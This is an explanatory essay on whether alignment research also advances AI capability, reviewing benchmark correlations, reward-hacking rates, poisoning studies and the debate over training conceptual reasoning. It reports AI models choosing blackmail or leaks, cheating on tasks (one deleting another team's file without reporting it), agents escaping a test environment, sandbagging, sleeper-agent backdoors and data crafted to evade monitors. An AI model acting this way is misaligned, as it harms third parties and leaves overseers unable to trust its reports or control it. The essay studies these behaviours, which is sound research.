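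Greater capability may also raise safety scores, which is the reverse of the dual-use claim. For the 21 chat models with usable estimates of training compute, MT-Bench scores correlated with compute at 79.8%, about as strongly as with capability. The simplest explanation is that more computing power produces a model that knows more and answers better, even without alignment research. Companies with large budgets can also afford more safety training, which would push both scores up.

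Ren and colleagues considered comparing safety methods on one fixed model, but doubted that people would keep doing so. Early research on robustness to corrupted images used metrics that controlled for general performance, and later work gradually stopped using them. The bias test BBQ includes unambiguous questions, which its designers meant for comparison with the ambiguous ones. Scores on the unambiguous questions correlate with capability at 76.8%, but Google DeepMind has reported them as a safety result. This is a good argument for designing tests on which capability alone can't raise scores. But a test that is easy to misuse in advertising can still measure a method's effect well on one model.

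### What later comparisons found

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, came closest to repeating the exercise on newer models. They built a simpler capability score from two knowledge tests and compared it with how models behave as agents. Among 20 models, it correlated at 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks. Its relation to safety was weaker and less steady:

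| Safety measure | First set of models | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Not resorting to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Refusing harmful requests despite jailbreaks | 0.08 (21 models) | 0.34 (41 models) |

Both changes are small enough to be chance. Wang and colleagues had already found that small samples can mislead. Two of their safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

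Safety depended more consistently on who trained a model than on how capable it was. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, averaging −0.14 for blackmail and leaks and 0.26 for jailbreaks. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, differences between developers still accounted for roughly a third of the variation in blackmail and leaks and more than half of the variation in jailbreaks. Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. These results suggest that training choices make similarly capable models differ in safety, but the evidence is limited because each developer contributed only a few models and a knowledge test may miss the abilities that matter for an agent.

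Wang and colleagues also found that the choice of metric can create or remove a link with capability, as the Brier score did. R-Judge, a benchmark on which models label records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe, uses a score called F1. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlates at 0.71 with one of the knowledge tests. The share of safe records that a model correctly labels safe correlates with the same test at only 0.16. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, so that a model can't come first by refusing everything.

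Other researchers have found little connection. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models take harmful actions as agents, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena. LMArena is the new name of Chatbot Arena, which Ren and colleagues used to measure alignment rather than capability. Both uses are defensible if alignment means pleasing users, so a result can depend heavily on which of the two a researcher says a test measures.

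Safety benchmarks may also not measure a single property. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that capability benchmarks rank models in similar orders, while benchmarks for refusal, bias or safety detection often have correlations near or below zero even with others of the same type. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the data from *Safetywashing* and finds that, among nine tests with low capability correlations, many barely correlate with one another either, apart from the three jailbreak tests. Removing the effect of capability from a set of safety scores therefore doesn't leave a single measure of alignment.

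### Does capability explain which models cheat?

The newest comparison covers reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task by taking a shortcut that defeats its purpose. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The models' cheating rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

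| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

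At first sight, greater capability seems to reduce cheating. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, and they also held the top two places on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index when Kimi K3 came out in the summer. Newer models also cheated much less than their predecessors. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model cheated less than a third as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash.

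But each new generation of models usually gets new training as well as more capability, and OpenAI had a particular reason to train against cheating. In July, its agents escaped the closed environment of a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to fool the scorer. The top rates are also too close to rank with confidence. Gray Swan's uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%.

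Models rank differently on Gray Swan's other tests. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Because the two safety rankings differ this much, something other than capability must affect at least one of them.

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) set models hacking tasks with explicit limits and used a language model to flag runs that broke them. Every model cheated in some runs, and AISI found no clear trend with capability in either direction. It attributes the differences between models largely to how developers trained them, including alignment training. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, over 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1%,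 GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. The margin of error is about three points, so these three successive models are hard to tell apart. The rates are lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating, and they can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's because the tasks differ.

Capability may thus explain part of Gray Swan's spread, but 20 models from a handful of developers are too few to show how much. Cheating can also raise the capability score. AISI checks transcripts by hand for this reason, and says cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Suppose a model honestly solves 60 of 100 tasks and gets credit for 10 more by cheating. Training that stopped the cheating would lower its score from 70 to 60, which would look like an alignment tax even though the model was no less capable.

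## Which alignment findings do little for capability?

In a 2022 series of essays, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Thomas Woodside proposed that researchers measure a safety goal and general performance before and after applying a method, so the test doesn't depend on comparing different models. They ask researchers to prefer methods that improve only the safety measure. They also don't want general performance to fall, since that would make developers less likely to adopt the method.

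### The before-and-after test

Suppose a model sticks to the truth in 50% of conversations where a user presses it to agree with something false, and gets 60% of general exam questions right. One team rewards the model for saying what it believes. Another trains it on more textbooks, which makes it surer of its facts.

| Model | Truthful under pressure | Exam questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 60% |
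| After rewards for candour | 70% | 60.5% |
| After more textbooks | 70% | 66% |

Both methods add 20 points of truthfulness, but Hendrycks and Woodside would prefer the rewards for candour, because the textbooks also made the model more capable in general. They illustrate the difference with a trend line. If models typically gain 2 points of truthfulness for each extra point on the exam, the part of a safety gain that capability doesn't explain is:

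ΔS − 2 · ΔC

Here ΔS is the change in truthfulness and ΔC is the change in the exam score, so ΔS − ΔC is 20 − 12 = 8 points for the textbooks and 20 − 1 = 19 points for candour. The real example comes from image classifiers, where programs that recognise ordinary pictures more accurately also tend to be better at flagging unfamiliar ones. Extending that trend to perfect recognition would give a flagging score of only about 88%, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. A higher score would require methods that do something other than improve recognition.

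Small capability gains are hard to rule out this way. If each model answers its own set of 1,000 exam questions, the difference between their scores is uncertain by about 4 points either way, so the half-point gain from candour could easily be chance. Narrowing that to half a point would take about 74,000 questions per model. Giving both models the same questions reduces the uncertainty, but a researcher can usually show only that a gain is small.

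The result also depends on what counts as general performance. Hendrycks and Woodside's list includes reasoning and planning, but also helpfulness and following clear instructions. By that list, InstructGPT became much more capable, even though its academic scores mostly stayed level or fell. They therefore advise researchers to choose narrow safety goals. Truthfulness, for instance, combines accuracy, calibration and honesty. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia is inaccurate, while one that knows the capital is Canberra but says Sydney to please a user is dishonest. Only the first model needs new knowledge to correct its fault.

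### Sycophancy, cheating and test awareness

Findings about a model's tendencies should do little for capability, because a model can change how it uses its abilities without gaining or losing any. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner looked for training methods that reduce ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods and tested them on open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, the best method also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

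The rules made it hard to raise a safety score just by making the model smarter. The agents couldn't train it on text from a stronger model, and each method had about 30 minutes on one chip. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed, so an improvement from 40 to 70 out of 100 counted as 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark scored zero, even if it did well on the others.

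Chen and colleagues also tested broad knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. They rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score on any of these fell entirely below the original model's interval. On a 500-question test, a model that dropped from 60% to 52% would still pass. A model that improved by any amount would also pass, because the check detects only losses. The study is good evidence that developers can reduce these failures with little loss of capability, but weaker evidence that the fixes don't improve capability.

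The human baseline suggests that lost capability is often the bigger problem. Experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. For three of those seven, no idea both improved every safety benchmark and passed the capability check. A finding that improves alignment but lowers capability contradicts the strong claim just as much as one that leaves capability unchanged.

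Cheating is the hardest of these tendencies to separate from capability. A company can leave a coding agent to work alone for hours only if the agent doesn't fake its results, so an agent that cheats less is easier to use even if it knows no more. Less cheating could also increase capability in the strict sense by improving training. If a tenth of rewarded attempts succeed through shortcuts, part of the training teaches shortcuts, and blocking them lets the same computing power teach the real skill. Reducing sycophancy probably offers less, since it helps mainly when a user's suggestion would have misled the model.

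A model may also behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes how researchers build such models on purpose so they can practise on them. For the paper, a language model wrote paired examples that differ only in how much oversight the hidden instructions suggest. One group of models learned to answer properly under high oversight and misbehave under low oversight, while control models learned only the good answers. Nothing in this training makes either group better at mathematics or coding, so there is little reason to expect that a method for removing the difference between them would improve those skills.

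Work on test awareness could still raise scores. A model might hold back on tests it recognises, solving 50% of the problems when it could solve 70%. A developer who stopped this would record a 20-point improvement, though the model would only be using ability it already had. Recognising the situation is also useful, because an assistant should answer a medical student's exercise differently from a real emergency. Training a model to ignore cues about its situation could make it a worse assistant.

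### Finding hidden behaviour and where it came from

A detector doesn't change the model it examines. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, gives the example of sleeper agents, which are models that researchers have trained to misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. Standard tests of behaviour miss the problem, but a 2024 study found that researchers could detect it in the models' internal activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that training a model on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in its internal activity, from which simple tools can reveal the subject.

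Detecting a problem doesn't by itself align a model. The alignment gain comes when the developer retrains the model or decides not to release it, and the effect on capability depends on that decision too. Looking inside the model can also add little. Barez and colleagues report that current interpretability tools gave AI agents investigating other models no clear advantage over agents that only question the model and study its answers.

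Researchers also try to catch the problem earlier, in the training data. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), GPT-5 reads 100 to 200 examples from a dataset of 1,000, looking for patterns that would teach a model to deceive or make things up, including ones that appear only alongside a particular cue. It then writes a report that feeds into a forecast of how the trained model will misbehave. This audit can miss rare patterns. If 10 of the 1,000 examples carry a pattern, a random sample of 150 misses all ten about one time in five.

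Tracing behaviour to training data is much easier to use for capability than detection is, because a developer could use the same auditor to find examples that teach careful arithmetic. Data-selection methods built on sparse autoencoders already do something similar for instruction-following. Other methods start from a known behaviour and estimate which training examples caused it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) points out that these methods can't screen data before training, when there is no behaviour to trace. This seriously limits their use for safety, where the worst failures may be ones nobody has seen. It matters much less for capability, because a developer who wants better proofs can start from a proof the model got right.

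### Removing abilities

Some safety research aims to make a model less capable. Developers can try to keep knowledge about biological weapons out of a model by filtering its training data, or try to erase that knowledge after training. If they succeed, the model becomes less capable in that subject and should stay about as capable in others.

Successful erasure is hard to confirm. Barez and colleagues warn that erasure may leave some of the ability accessible through certain prompts, and that a model can develop a backup pathway after researchers remove the mechanism they found. Successful removal also wouldn't refute the strong claim, which is about findings that improve alignment. Removing a model's ability to explain how to make a pathogen makes it safer without aligning it more closely with its developers' intentions.

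The research that makes it possible to remove knowledge from a model is more useful for capability than the removal itself. To erase a fact, researchers look for where the model stores it, and knowing the location also lets someone replace the fact. Barez and colleagues describe two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, that can insert misinformation as easily as they correct errors. Inserting misinformation is dual-use only in the older sense. Correcting errors is a modest capability gain, since a developer could update an outdated fact without retraining the model.

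### Knowing how alignment fails

Two studies in autumn 2026 exposed weaknesses in how developers screen training data. In one, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned while passing a monitor like those Anthropic uses. They deliberately gave Claude an advantage by letting it practise against the monitor. With enough attempts Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. Anthropic has other defences and never deployed the resulting models. Examples that got through could help developers test and improve future monitors.

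Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a screen can miss a problem even when it examines the harmful data directly. In their experiments, poisoned examples that had little effect alone created a hidden backdoor once the team added clean, contrasting examples. One of the traits they tested was a harmless one, answering in German. A small model trained only on the poisoned examples never picked it up, so an audit that tested those examples separately would have found nothing wrong. After the team mixed in clean examples, the model answered in German to most prompts that contained a particular cue, and in English otherwise.

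Other work from the same months makes filtering look even less reliable. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that data which is well aligned in its original context can still misalign a model, so checking examples one at a time may not be enough. *Knowingly Wrong* reports that models trained on false facts became more misaligned the more they still believed the truth. The same false fact caused less misalignment when the training data described a world in which it was true. Neither dataset looked more harmful than the other, and a simple classifier could tell them apart only by surface wording. Standard benchmarks could still catch the misalignment after training, because it was broad.

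Knowing several ways to spoil a model doesn't teach people how to improve one, and the immediate use of these findings is to build better screens. These findings could also help an attacker, but that is again dual-use in the older sense.

The explanation for a failure may be more useful for capability than the failure itself. Clarke and colleagues suggest that when every poisoned example contains both the task and the cue, the data don't show which one the trait goes with, and the model tends to associate it with the task. Clean examples of the same task without the cue show that the trait goes with the cue. They found the same effect in a small image classifier, so it isn't limited to language models. A developer who wanted a model to write formally for lawyers and casually for everyone else might use the same principle. But the principle is about teaching a model when to do something, and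 there is no evidence yet that it helps to teach a harder skill.

The method of Balcells Obeso and colleagues transfers more directly to capability work. They turned a safety question into a score and let an AI agent search for data that raises it. If someone replaced that score with a mathematics benchmark, the agent would be doing capability research. But capability researchers already search for training data that raises benchmark scores, so the study probably gave them little new.

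### Deciding what a model should value

Most of the findings so far help a developer bring about a behaviour that somebody has already chosen. Barez and colleagues point out that choosing the behaviour is a separate problem. A researcher who understands the mechanism behind refusals can check and adjust it, but this understanding "does not indicate what the model should value". For example, it doesn't tell the researcher whether a model should refuse to help a journalist obtain leaked documents. Similarly, in the work of Chen and colleagues, agents searched for methods while people chose the failures and benchmarks. Someone had to decide, for instance, that a model fails when a person's demographic group shapes what the model writes about them.

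These decisions should add little capability, because a model's abilities don't depend on which of two defensible answers its developers prefer. Hendrycks and Woodside make a similar argument for teaching models about ethics instead of users' preferences. When people compare two summaries, they prefer the better-written one, so a model that learns their preferences also learns to summarise. Ethical theories contain much less information about how to do ordinary tasks. Hendrycks and Woodside suggest, for example, a moral parliament, in which several ethical views jointly judge a proposed action and the system asks people for help when it is unsure.

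Hendrycks and Woodside themselves give a good counterexample. Consequentialism judges actions by their outcomes, so applying it well requires predicting outcomes well. Someone could therefore improve a model's ethics by improving its general ability to predict the world, which is a capability. They advise against this. Making AI systems good at moral philosophy would also add a skill, whereas settling a moral question for them would not.

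### The theory of agency

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, developed the most abstract branch of alignment research. Its researchers study what it means for a system to have goals, reason about itself and build successors. One result, logical induction, describes how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't been proved or disproved. For example, a reasoner that hasn't computed a distant digit of pi should give each possible digit a probability of about 10%, even though the answer is already fixed.

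Abram Demski, a former MIRI researcher, describes a related research programme in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. Demski asks under what conditions an AI system that can modify itself will keep the properties that make it safe. This is hard because the system has to trust a successor that may be smarter than it is and whose actions it can't predict in detail.

Theory of this kind seems far from any product. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, MIRI acknowledged that machine-learning researchers weren't using logical induction and weren't meant to, since its purpose was to make people less confused. But in the same document, MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless someone specifically decided to release them.

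MIRI kept some of its research private partly for fear of speeding up capability. It also wanted to spend its time on research instead of explanation, and thought that half-formed ideas would be of little use to outsiders. Some researchers reported avoiding whole lines of thought because they hadn't worked out whether the ideas might be dangerous. They could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a further decision.

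MIRI used two comparisons from mathematics to explain the fear that alignment research would also advance capability. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, so that multiplying a value between 1.9 and 2.1 by one between 2.9 and 3.1 gives a result between 5.51 and 6.51. This guarantees that the true answer lies within the bounds, but it doesn't make a computer any faster. If the theory of alignment resembles interval arithmetic, MIRI should publish it as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. MIRI thought that it was very hard to predict which kind of insight its research would produce, and that finding out could take years. The worry mattered less if existing methods were already close to human-level AI, because new theory would then have little time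 to influence capability.

Demski thinks secrecy slowed MIRI's work considerably because secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets, though others at MIRI disagreed. A MIRI employee has since written that a research push in 2020 and 2021 did not succeed, and that outsiders overestimate how much the institute withheld for fear of speeding up AI. By 2024, MIRI had made policy and communications its main focus, and it closed the team that worked on the theory of agency.

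There is no well-known case of MIRI's published theory, such as logical induction, making an AI system more capable. Outsiders can't test the work MIRI has kept secret. People often cite that secrecy as a sign that even abstract alignment research is dual-use, but it shows only that the researchers were worried.

### Is it the content or the lack of a buyer?

A finding may do little for capability because of its content, or only because nobody has tried to profit from it. The content is the reason if a well-funded team that cared only about capability would still gain nothing from the finding. If the team would gain a lot, the finding has only lacked a commercial use, and it may improve capability later. Probes, for example, were mainly a way to study models before developers began using them to compute rewards.

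The table applies this test to the findings above. The answers are judgements, since nobody has run the experiment.

| Finding | What the team could gain | Likely source of resistance |
|---|---|---|
| How to reduce sycophancy | Better answers when a user's suggestion is wrong | Mostly content |
| How to reduce cheating | Cleaner rewards in training | Little resistance |
| How to remove test awareness | More accurate measurements | Content |
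| How to detect hidden behaviour | A way to debug failed training runs | Partly lack of use |
| How to trace behaviour to data | Better choice of training data | Little resistance |
| How to remove an ability | Almost nothing from removal, some gain from editing facts | Content |
| How training data misaligns a model | Clues about how models generalise | Partly lack of use |
| What a model should value | Almost nothing | Content |
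| Theory of agency | Unknown | Unknown |

The best evidence that a finding's content alone can keep it from improving capability comes from adversarial robustness, a field with plenty of researchers and obvious commercial uses. It studies how to stop small, deliberate changes to an input from fooling a model, such as a few altered pixels that make a program misread a road sign. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote in 2022 that almost none of the field's papers had improved ordinary accuracy. Many machine-learning researchers would have welcomed such a gain, so its absence is informative. A lack of gains from the theory of agency isn't informative in the same way, because very few people have tried to apply it.

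Even a finding whose content makes it hard to use for improving capability could speed up AI by making products easier to sell, as Nielsen describes. Hendrycks and Woodside accept that a pure safety improvement can have this effect, but think it is very small compared with the effect of working on capability directly.

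## Can someone skilled at alignment research always improve models too?

The dual-use claim can be read as being about the skills a researcher carries from one project to the next. In its strong form, the claim is that every skilled alignment researcher could also make models more capable. People are the obvious test case, but AI systems now do alignment research too, and the answer may matter more for them.

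### People who have done both

Some of the people who developed RLHF also did leading capability work. Tom Brown and Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2017 paper on training deep neural networks from human preferences, and in 2020 they co-wrote the paper that introduced GPT-3, with Brown as first author. At OpenAI, Hunter Lightman worked on grading the steps of mathematical reasoning, then joined the team that built o1.

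These careers show that one person can have both abilities, but not that alignment research taught them to improve models. John Schulman moved in the opposite direction, first developing PPO as a general training algorithm and then working on InstructGPT, which used it. Anyone who could make human feedback work on deep networks in 2017 was already good at deep learning, and might have done much the same capability work without studying alignment. Famous careers are also a biased sample, because alignment researchers' failed attempts to build better models don't lead to well-known papers.

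Being able to improve models is also different from choosing to. Jan Leike, an author of both the 2017 paper and the InstructGPT paper, can clearly make language models more useful. He resigned from OpenAI in 2024, saying that safety had lost out to new products, and then worked on automating alignment research at Anthropic. Someone deciding whether to train more alignment researchers therefore needs to estimate both how many could do capability work and how many will. If 80 of 100 trainees could do it and 10 do, the strong form is false because of the 20 who couldn't, and the direct effect on capability comes from the 10.

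Alignment researchers inside a company have less control over whether their methods are used to improve models, because colleagues can use those methods whatever the researchers choose to work on. Daniel Tan, who writes about alignment research, guessed in May 2026 that AI companies have internal alignment findings they can never publish because the findings are too close to their post-training secrets. Outsiders can't see this work, but if Tan is right, published research understates the overlap between alignment and capability research in the area where the two kinds of staff do the most similar work.

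Alignment and capability researchers may have similar skills because they use the same methods. In *SLT for AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) describes three basic inputs to deep learning: the network's architecture and training objective, the algorithm that adjusts the network, and the training data. Hoogland argues that the data is the main difference between alignment and capability work. If so, a researcher who can already handle the first two inputs would need only different data to move from one kind of work to the other. But choosing good data takes knowledge of the subject. Someone who knows which conversations teach a model to admit uncertainty may not know which exercises teach it to prove theorems.

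The strong form fails for people whose alignment work involves no training. A mathematician who worked on logical induction, or a philosopher who helps decide what a model should value, may be excellent at alignment research but unable to find the fault in a failed training run. Many of them are probably clever enough to learn, but so are clever people who have never thought about alignment, so this isn't evidence that alignment skill includes the ability to improve models. The claim that alignment researchers can also improve models is much more convincing for those who do post-training, because they already practise most of what a capability team needs.

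### AI systems as alignment researchers

Leike could decline to work on products, but an AI system that is able to improve models has almost no choice about whether to do it. A developer whose AI system is good at alignment research can run thousands of copies of it and give them another goal the next day. The system could refuse, but developers train their systems to be cooperative.

Chen and colleagues set agents to work on sycophancy and other failures, using safety benchmarks. The agents would have been doing capability research if they had been given a coding benchmark instead. But Chen and colleagues measured how well the agents' methods worked, not the agents' skill at AI research in general. A direct test would give the agents the same half hour of computing time and ask them to raise a mathematics score. Researchers could then compare several generations of agents to see whether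 those better at reducing sycophancy are also better at raising the mathematics score, and by how much.

There is good reason to expect that someone skilled at alignment research could also improve models. METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in 2026 that agents were "exceptionally strong" on problems where it is easy to verify progress and try many approaches, but that their judgement and reliability were significantly worse than those of human experts. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* had predicted the strength, expecting training on verifiable rewards to produce systems that are narrowly superhuman at abstract tasks with easily checked answers. An alignment problem becomes this kind of task once somebody has turned it into a score, and little about it is then specific to alignment.

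Much of alignment research doesn't come with a score, though. Nobody can run an experiment to find out whether a plan would control an AI system far more capable than people, and a mistake the first time might be irreversible, so researchers have to rely on argument. Several of them want to train AI systems to be better at this kind of reasoning. Their proposal started a debate in 2026 about whether the skills that alignment needs can be separated from the skills that make AI better at AI research.

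### Improving the skills that alignment needs

In February 2026, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research published *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, in which Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny set out a version of the proposal. Deferring here means handing AI systems virtually all the work of building more capable and better aligned successors, along with managing other risks and making strategic decisions. Greenblatt and Stastny would prefer to have more time, but think a rushed developer may have no better option. In that case, they argue, it is safest to defer to systems only slightly more capable than necessary, because smarter systems are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme, that is, to pretend to be aligned while pursuing other aims.

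The mix of abilities matters because a system that is brilliant at engineering but has poor judgement would have to become far more capable overall before it could be trusted with alignment research. Greenblatt and Stastny therefore want to improve the abilities that might lag, such as handling messy conceptual problems, anticipating safety issues and making sound decisions without quick feedback. They hope that systems that are aligned and wise enough will make their successors more so, in which case the first systems would not have to be perfect. They don't know how easy it is to build systems good enough to start this process. They also acknowledge that pushing on particular abilities involves a trade-off, and even opponents of their proposal have credited them for saying so.

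In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Wei Dai hopes that AI systems that are better at strategy could help bring about a pause in AI development. Dai says this would work only if the systems were aligned, and that greater strategic competence could also make things worse. Opponents reply that AI companies, with the most computing power and the best models, would be best placed to use this skill for lobbying, probably against a pause. A defender answers that researchers could train models to judge whether a pause is needed rather than to argue for one, which would favour whichever side is right.

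Other researchers at Redwood have started building the data. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* defines conceptual reasoning as reasoning about questions whose true answers people can't access, and offers the data on request for AI safety and related research. One of these researchers, Caspar Oesterheld, also mentors at MATS, a fellowship for new alignment researchers, on a project to improve this ability in models. The group is deliberately trying to improve a capability because they think alignment needs it.

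Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, measure the ability with three tests:

1. Judging arguments. The model reads a position on a subject such as philosophy or AI risk, then rates arguments against it. Its score depends on how closely its ratings match those of expert readers. The test has 560 positions and 1,461 arguments.
2. Consistency. The model gives probabilities or preferences that have to fit together. If it puts the chance of A at 40% and the chance of both A and B at 50%, it has contradicted itself.
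3. Decision theory. The model answers 407 multiple-choice questions about situations such as dealing with a near copy of itself.

The first test counts for 60% of the index and the other two for 20% each. Because experts disagree, Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best possible model would score about 85 on the first test and 100 on the other two, so the highest realistic total is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led in August 2026 with 73.6.

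The results contain evidence for both sides. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024 among the companies' most generally capable models, so ordinary progress has been improving conceptual reasoning too. But at three companies, including Anthropic and Google, the model that led on many outside benchmarks wasn't the company's best on this index. Like other comparisons between finished models, these results don't show how training a model on conceptual reasoning would affect its other abilities.

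### Do the same weaknesses hold back both kinds of research?

Opponents of the proposal believe they can. Today's models often reason badly about what to believe, struggle with messy conceptual problems and are unreliable when no answer can be checked. These weaknesses make them worse at alignment research and, opponents think, at AI research in general. On this view, fixing them for the sake of alignment also speeds up AI progress, leaving less time for work that can't be hurried, such as negotiating a pause. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* had earlier made the related argument that if the main danger is AI systems producing plausible but worthless alignment work, capability and alignment researchers want the same improvement.

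ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, offers a way to estimate how much this might matter. In the model described there, researchers test ideas on a small scale and then run the best one at full scale. Two quantities determine how useful the result is. "Transfer" is the share of the small-scale gain that survives at full scale, and "validity" is how well the measured gain reflects what people really wanted. Suppose a change adds 10 points in a small test, keeps 60% of that at full scale, and has a validity of one half. The real gain is then 3 points. An AI system can learn to predict transfer from experience, because the full-scale run soon shows whether it was right. Validity is much harder to check.

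The forecast depends heavily on how fast AI systems improve at judging validity. Improvement is measured in standard deviations of researchers' judgement. In the baseline case, AI systems improve by 3 standard deviations a year at judging transfer but only 0.5 at judging validity, and AI that outperforms top human experts arrives in February 2029. If judgement of validity also improves by 3 a year, it arrives in June 2027, 20 months earlier. Those rates are assumptions, so the forecast illustrates what the opponents fear but isn't evidence that it will happen. The model also doesn't establish whether training on philosophy would improve judgement about validity. If it would, AI that outperforms top experts could arrive much sooner.

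### Logic puzzles and "Let's think step by step"

The opponents' evidence for such spillovers comes from two cases. In the first, training on logic problems improved models' scores on unrelated mathematics tests. For example, Logic-RL, a 2025 experiment, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 5,000 puzzles in which some speakers always lie and the others always tell the truth. The model then did better on mathematics competition problems, although it had not practised mathematics.

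The second case is step-by-step prompting. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) credits Wei and colleagues and Kojima and colleagues with showing in 2022 that models reason better when prompted to work step by step. By adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, Kojima's team raised the score of a version of InstructGPT on school mathematics problems from 10.4% to 40.7%. The prompt only elicited an ability the model already had. But developers then trained models to write out their reasoning, and that practice, combined with large-scale reinforcement learning, led to o1 and its successors. Opponents conclude that a method for eliciting better philosophical reasoning might be just as general, and that its inventors might not notice until someone else had used it.

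The prompt shows that a small elicitation trick can have very large consequences, but it is a poor example of alignment research raising capability. It was meant to produce better answers, and players of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game, already knew the trick. The logic puzzles don't come from alignment research either, and their answers are easy to check, unlike those in philosophy. Neither case involves the kind of training that Redwood's researchers have in mind, but both show that it is hard to predict how far an improvement in reasoning will spread.

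Defenders reply that training on one task rarely generalises widely. According to one researcher who works on conceptual reasoning data, people who train models for a living usually say that small amounts of training on one kind of task don't carry over very far. When this researcher suggests a philosophy dataset to them, they often answer that it is too remote from what customers ask for to help much. The researcher accepts several exceptions, including longer reasoning and training models to follow instructions. Pretraining generalises very well, but it uses an enormous amount of varied text.

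### What verifiable rewards already teach

The defenders' second point is about inventiveness, which alignment researchers and AI developers both want from models. When answers can be checked, as in mathematics, a developer can collect a huge number of attempts at a problem and reward the rare one that succeeds by an unexpected route. Training then makes that kind of idea more likely. This doesn't work in philosophy because nobody can reliably pick out the rare good attempt. Suppose a billion attempts include one brilliant argument, and a grader wrongly approves one in a thousand of the others. The grader will approve about a million bad arguments and at most one brilliant one, so training on its choices will mostly teach the model to fool the grader.

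A company that wanted more inventive AI researchers would do better to train on mathematics and engineering than on philosophy, so most of what philosophy data adds must be something else, such as skill at weighing considerations that nobody can measure. Defenders of training on philosophy expect this skill to matter less for designing better models, which depends on skills like running post-training at scale. Opponents think that inventing an architecture with a lasting memory, or a way for models to keep learning after release, mostly needs the sort of open-ended thinking that philosophy data would teach.

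Training on verifiable rewards might make models worse at philosophy. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate* proposes to test whether models become less willing to challenge a false premise as this training accumulates, for example when a question treats a contested moral theory as settled. The author adds that the same training also teaches skills that philosophy needs, such as sustaining a long argument, and may only suppress other abilities without deleting them. The hypothesis is untested, but if it is true, a developer could improve philosophical reasoning by undoing a side effect, which would probably do little for mathematics or coding.

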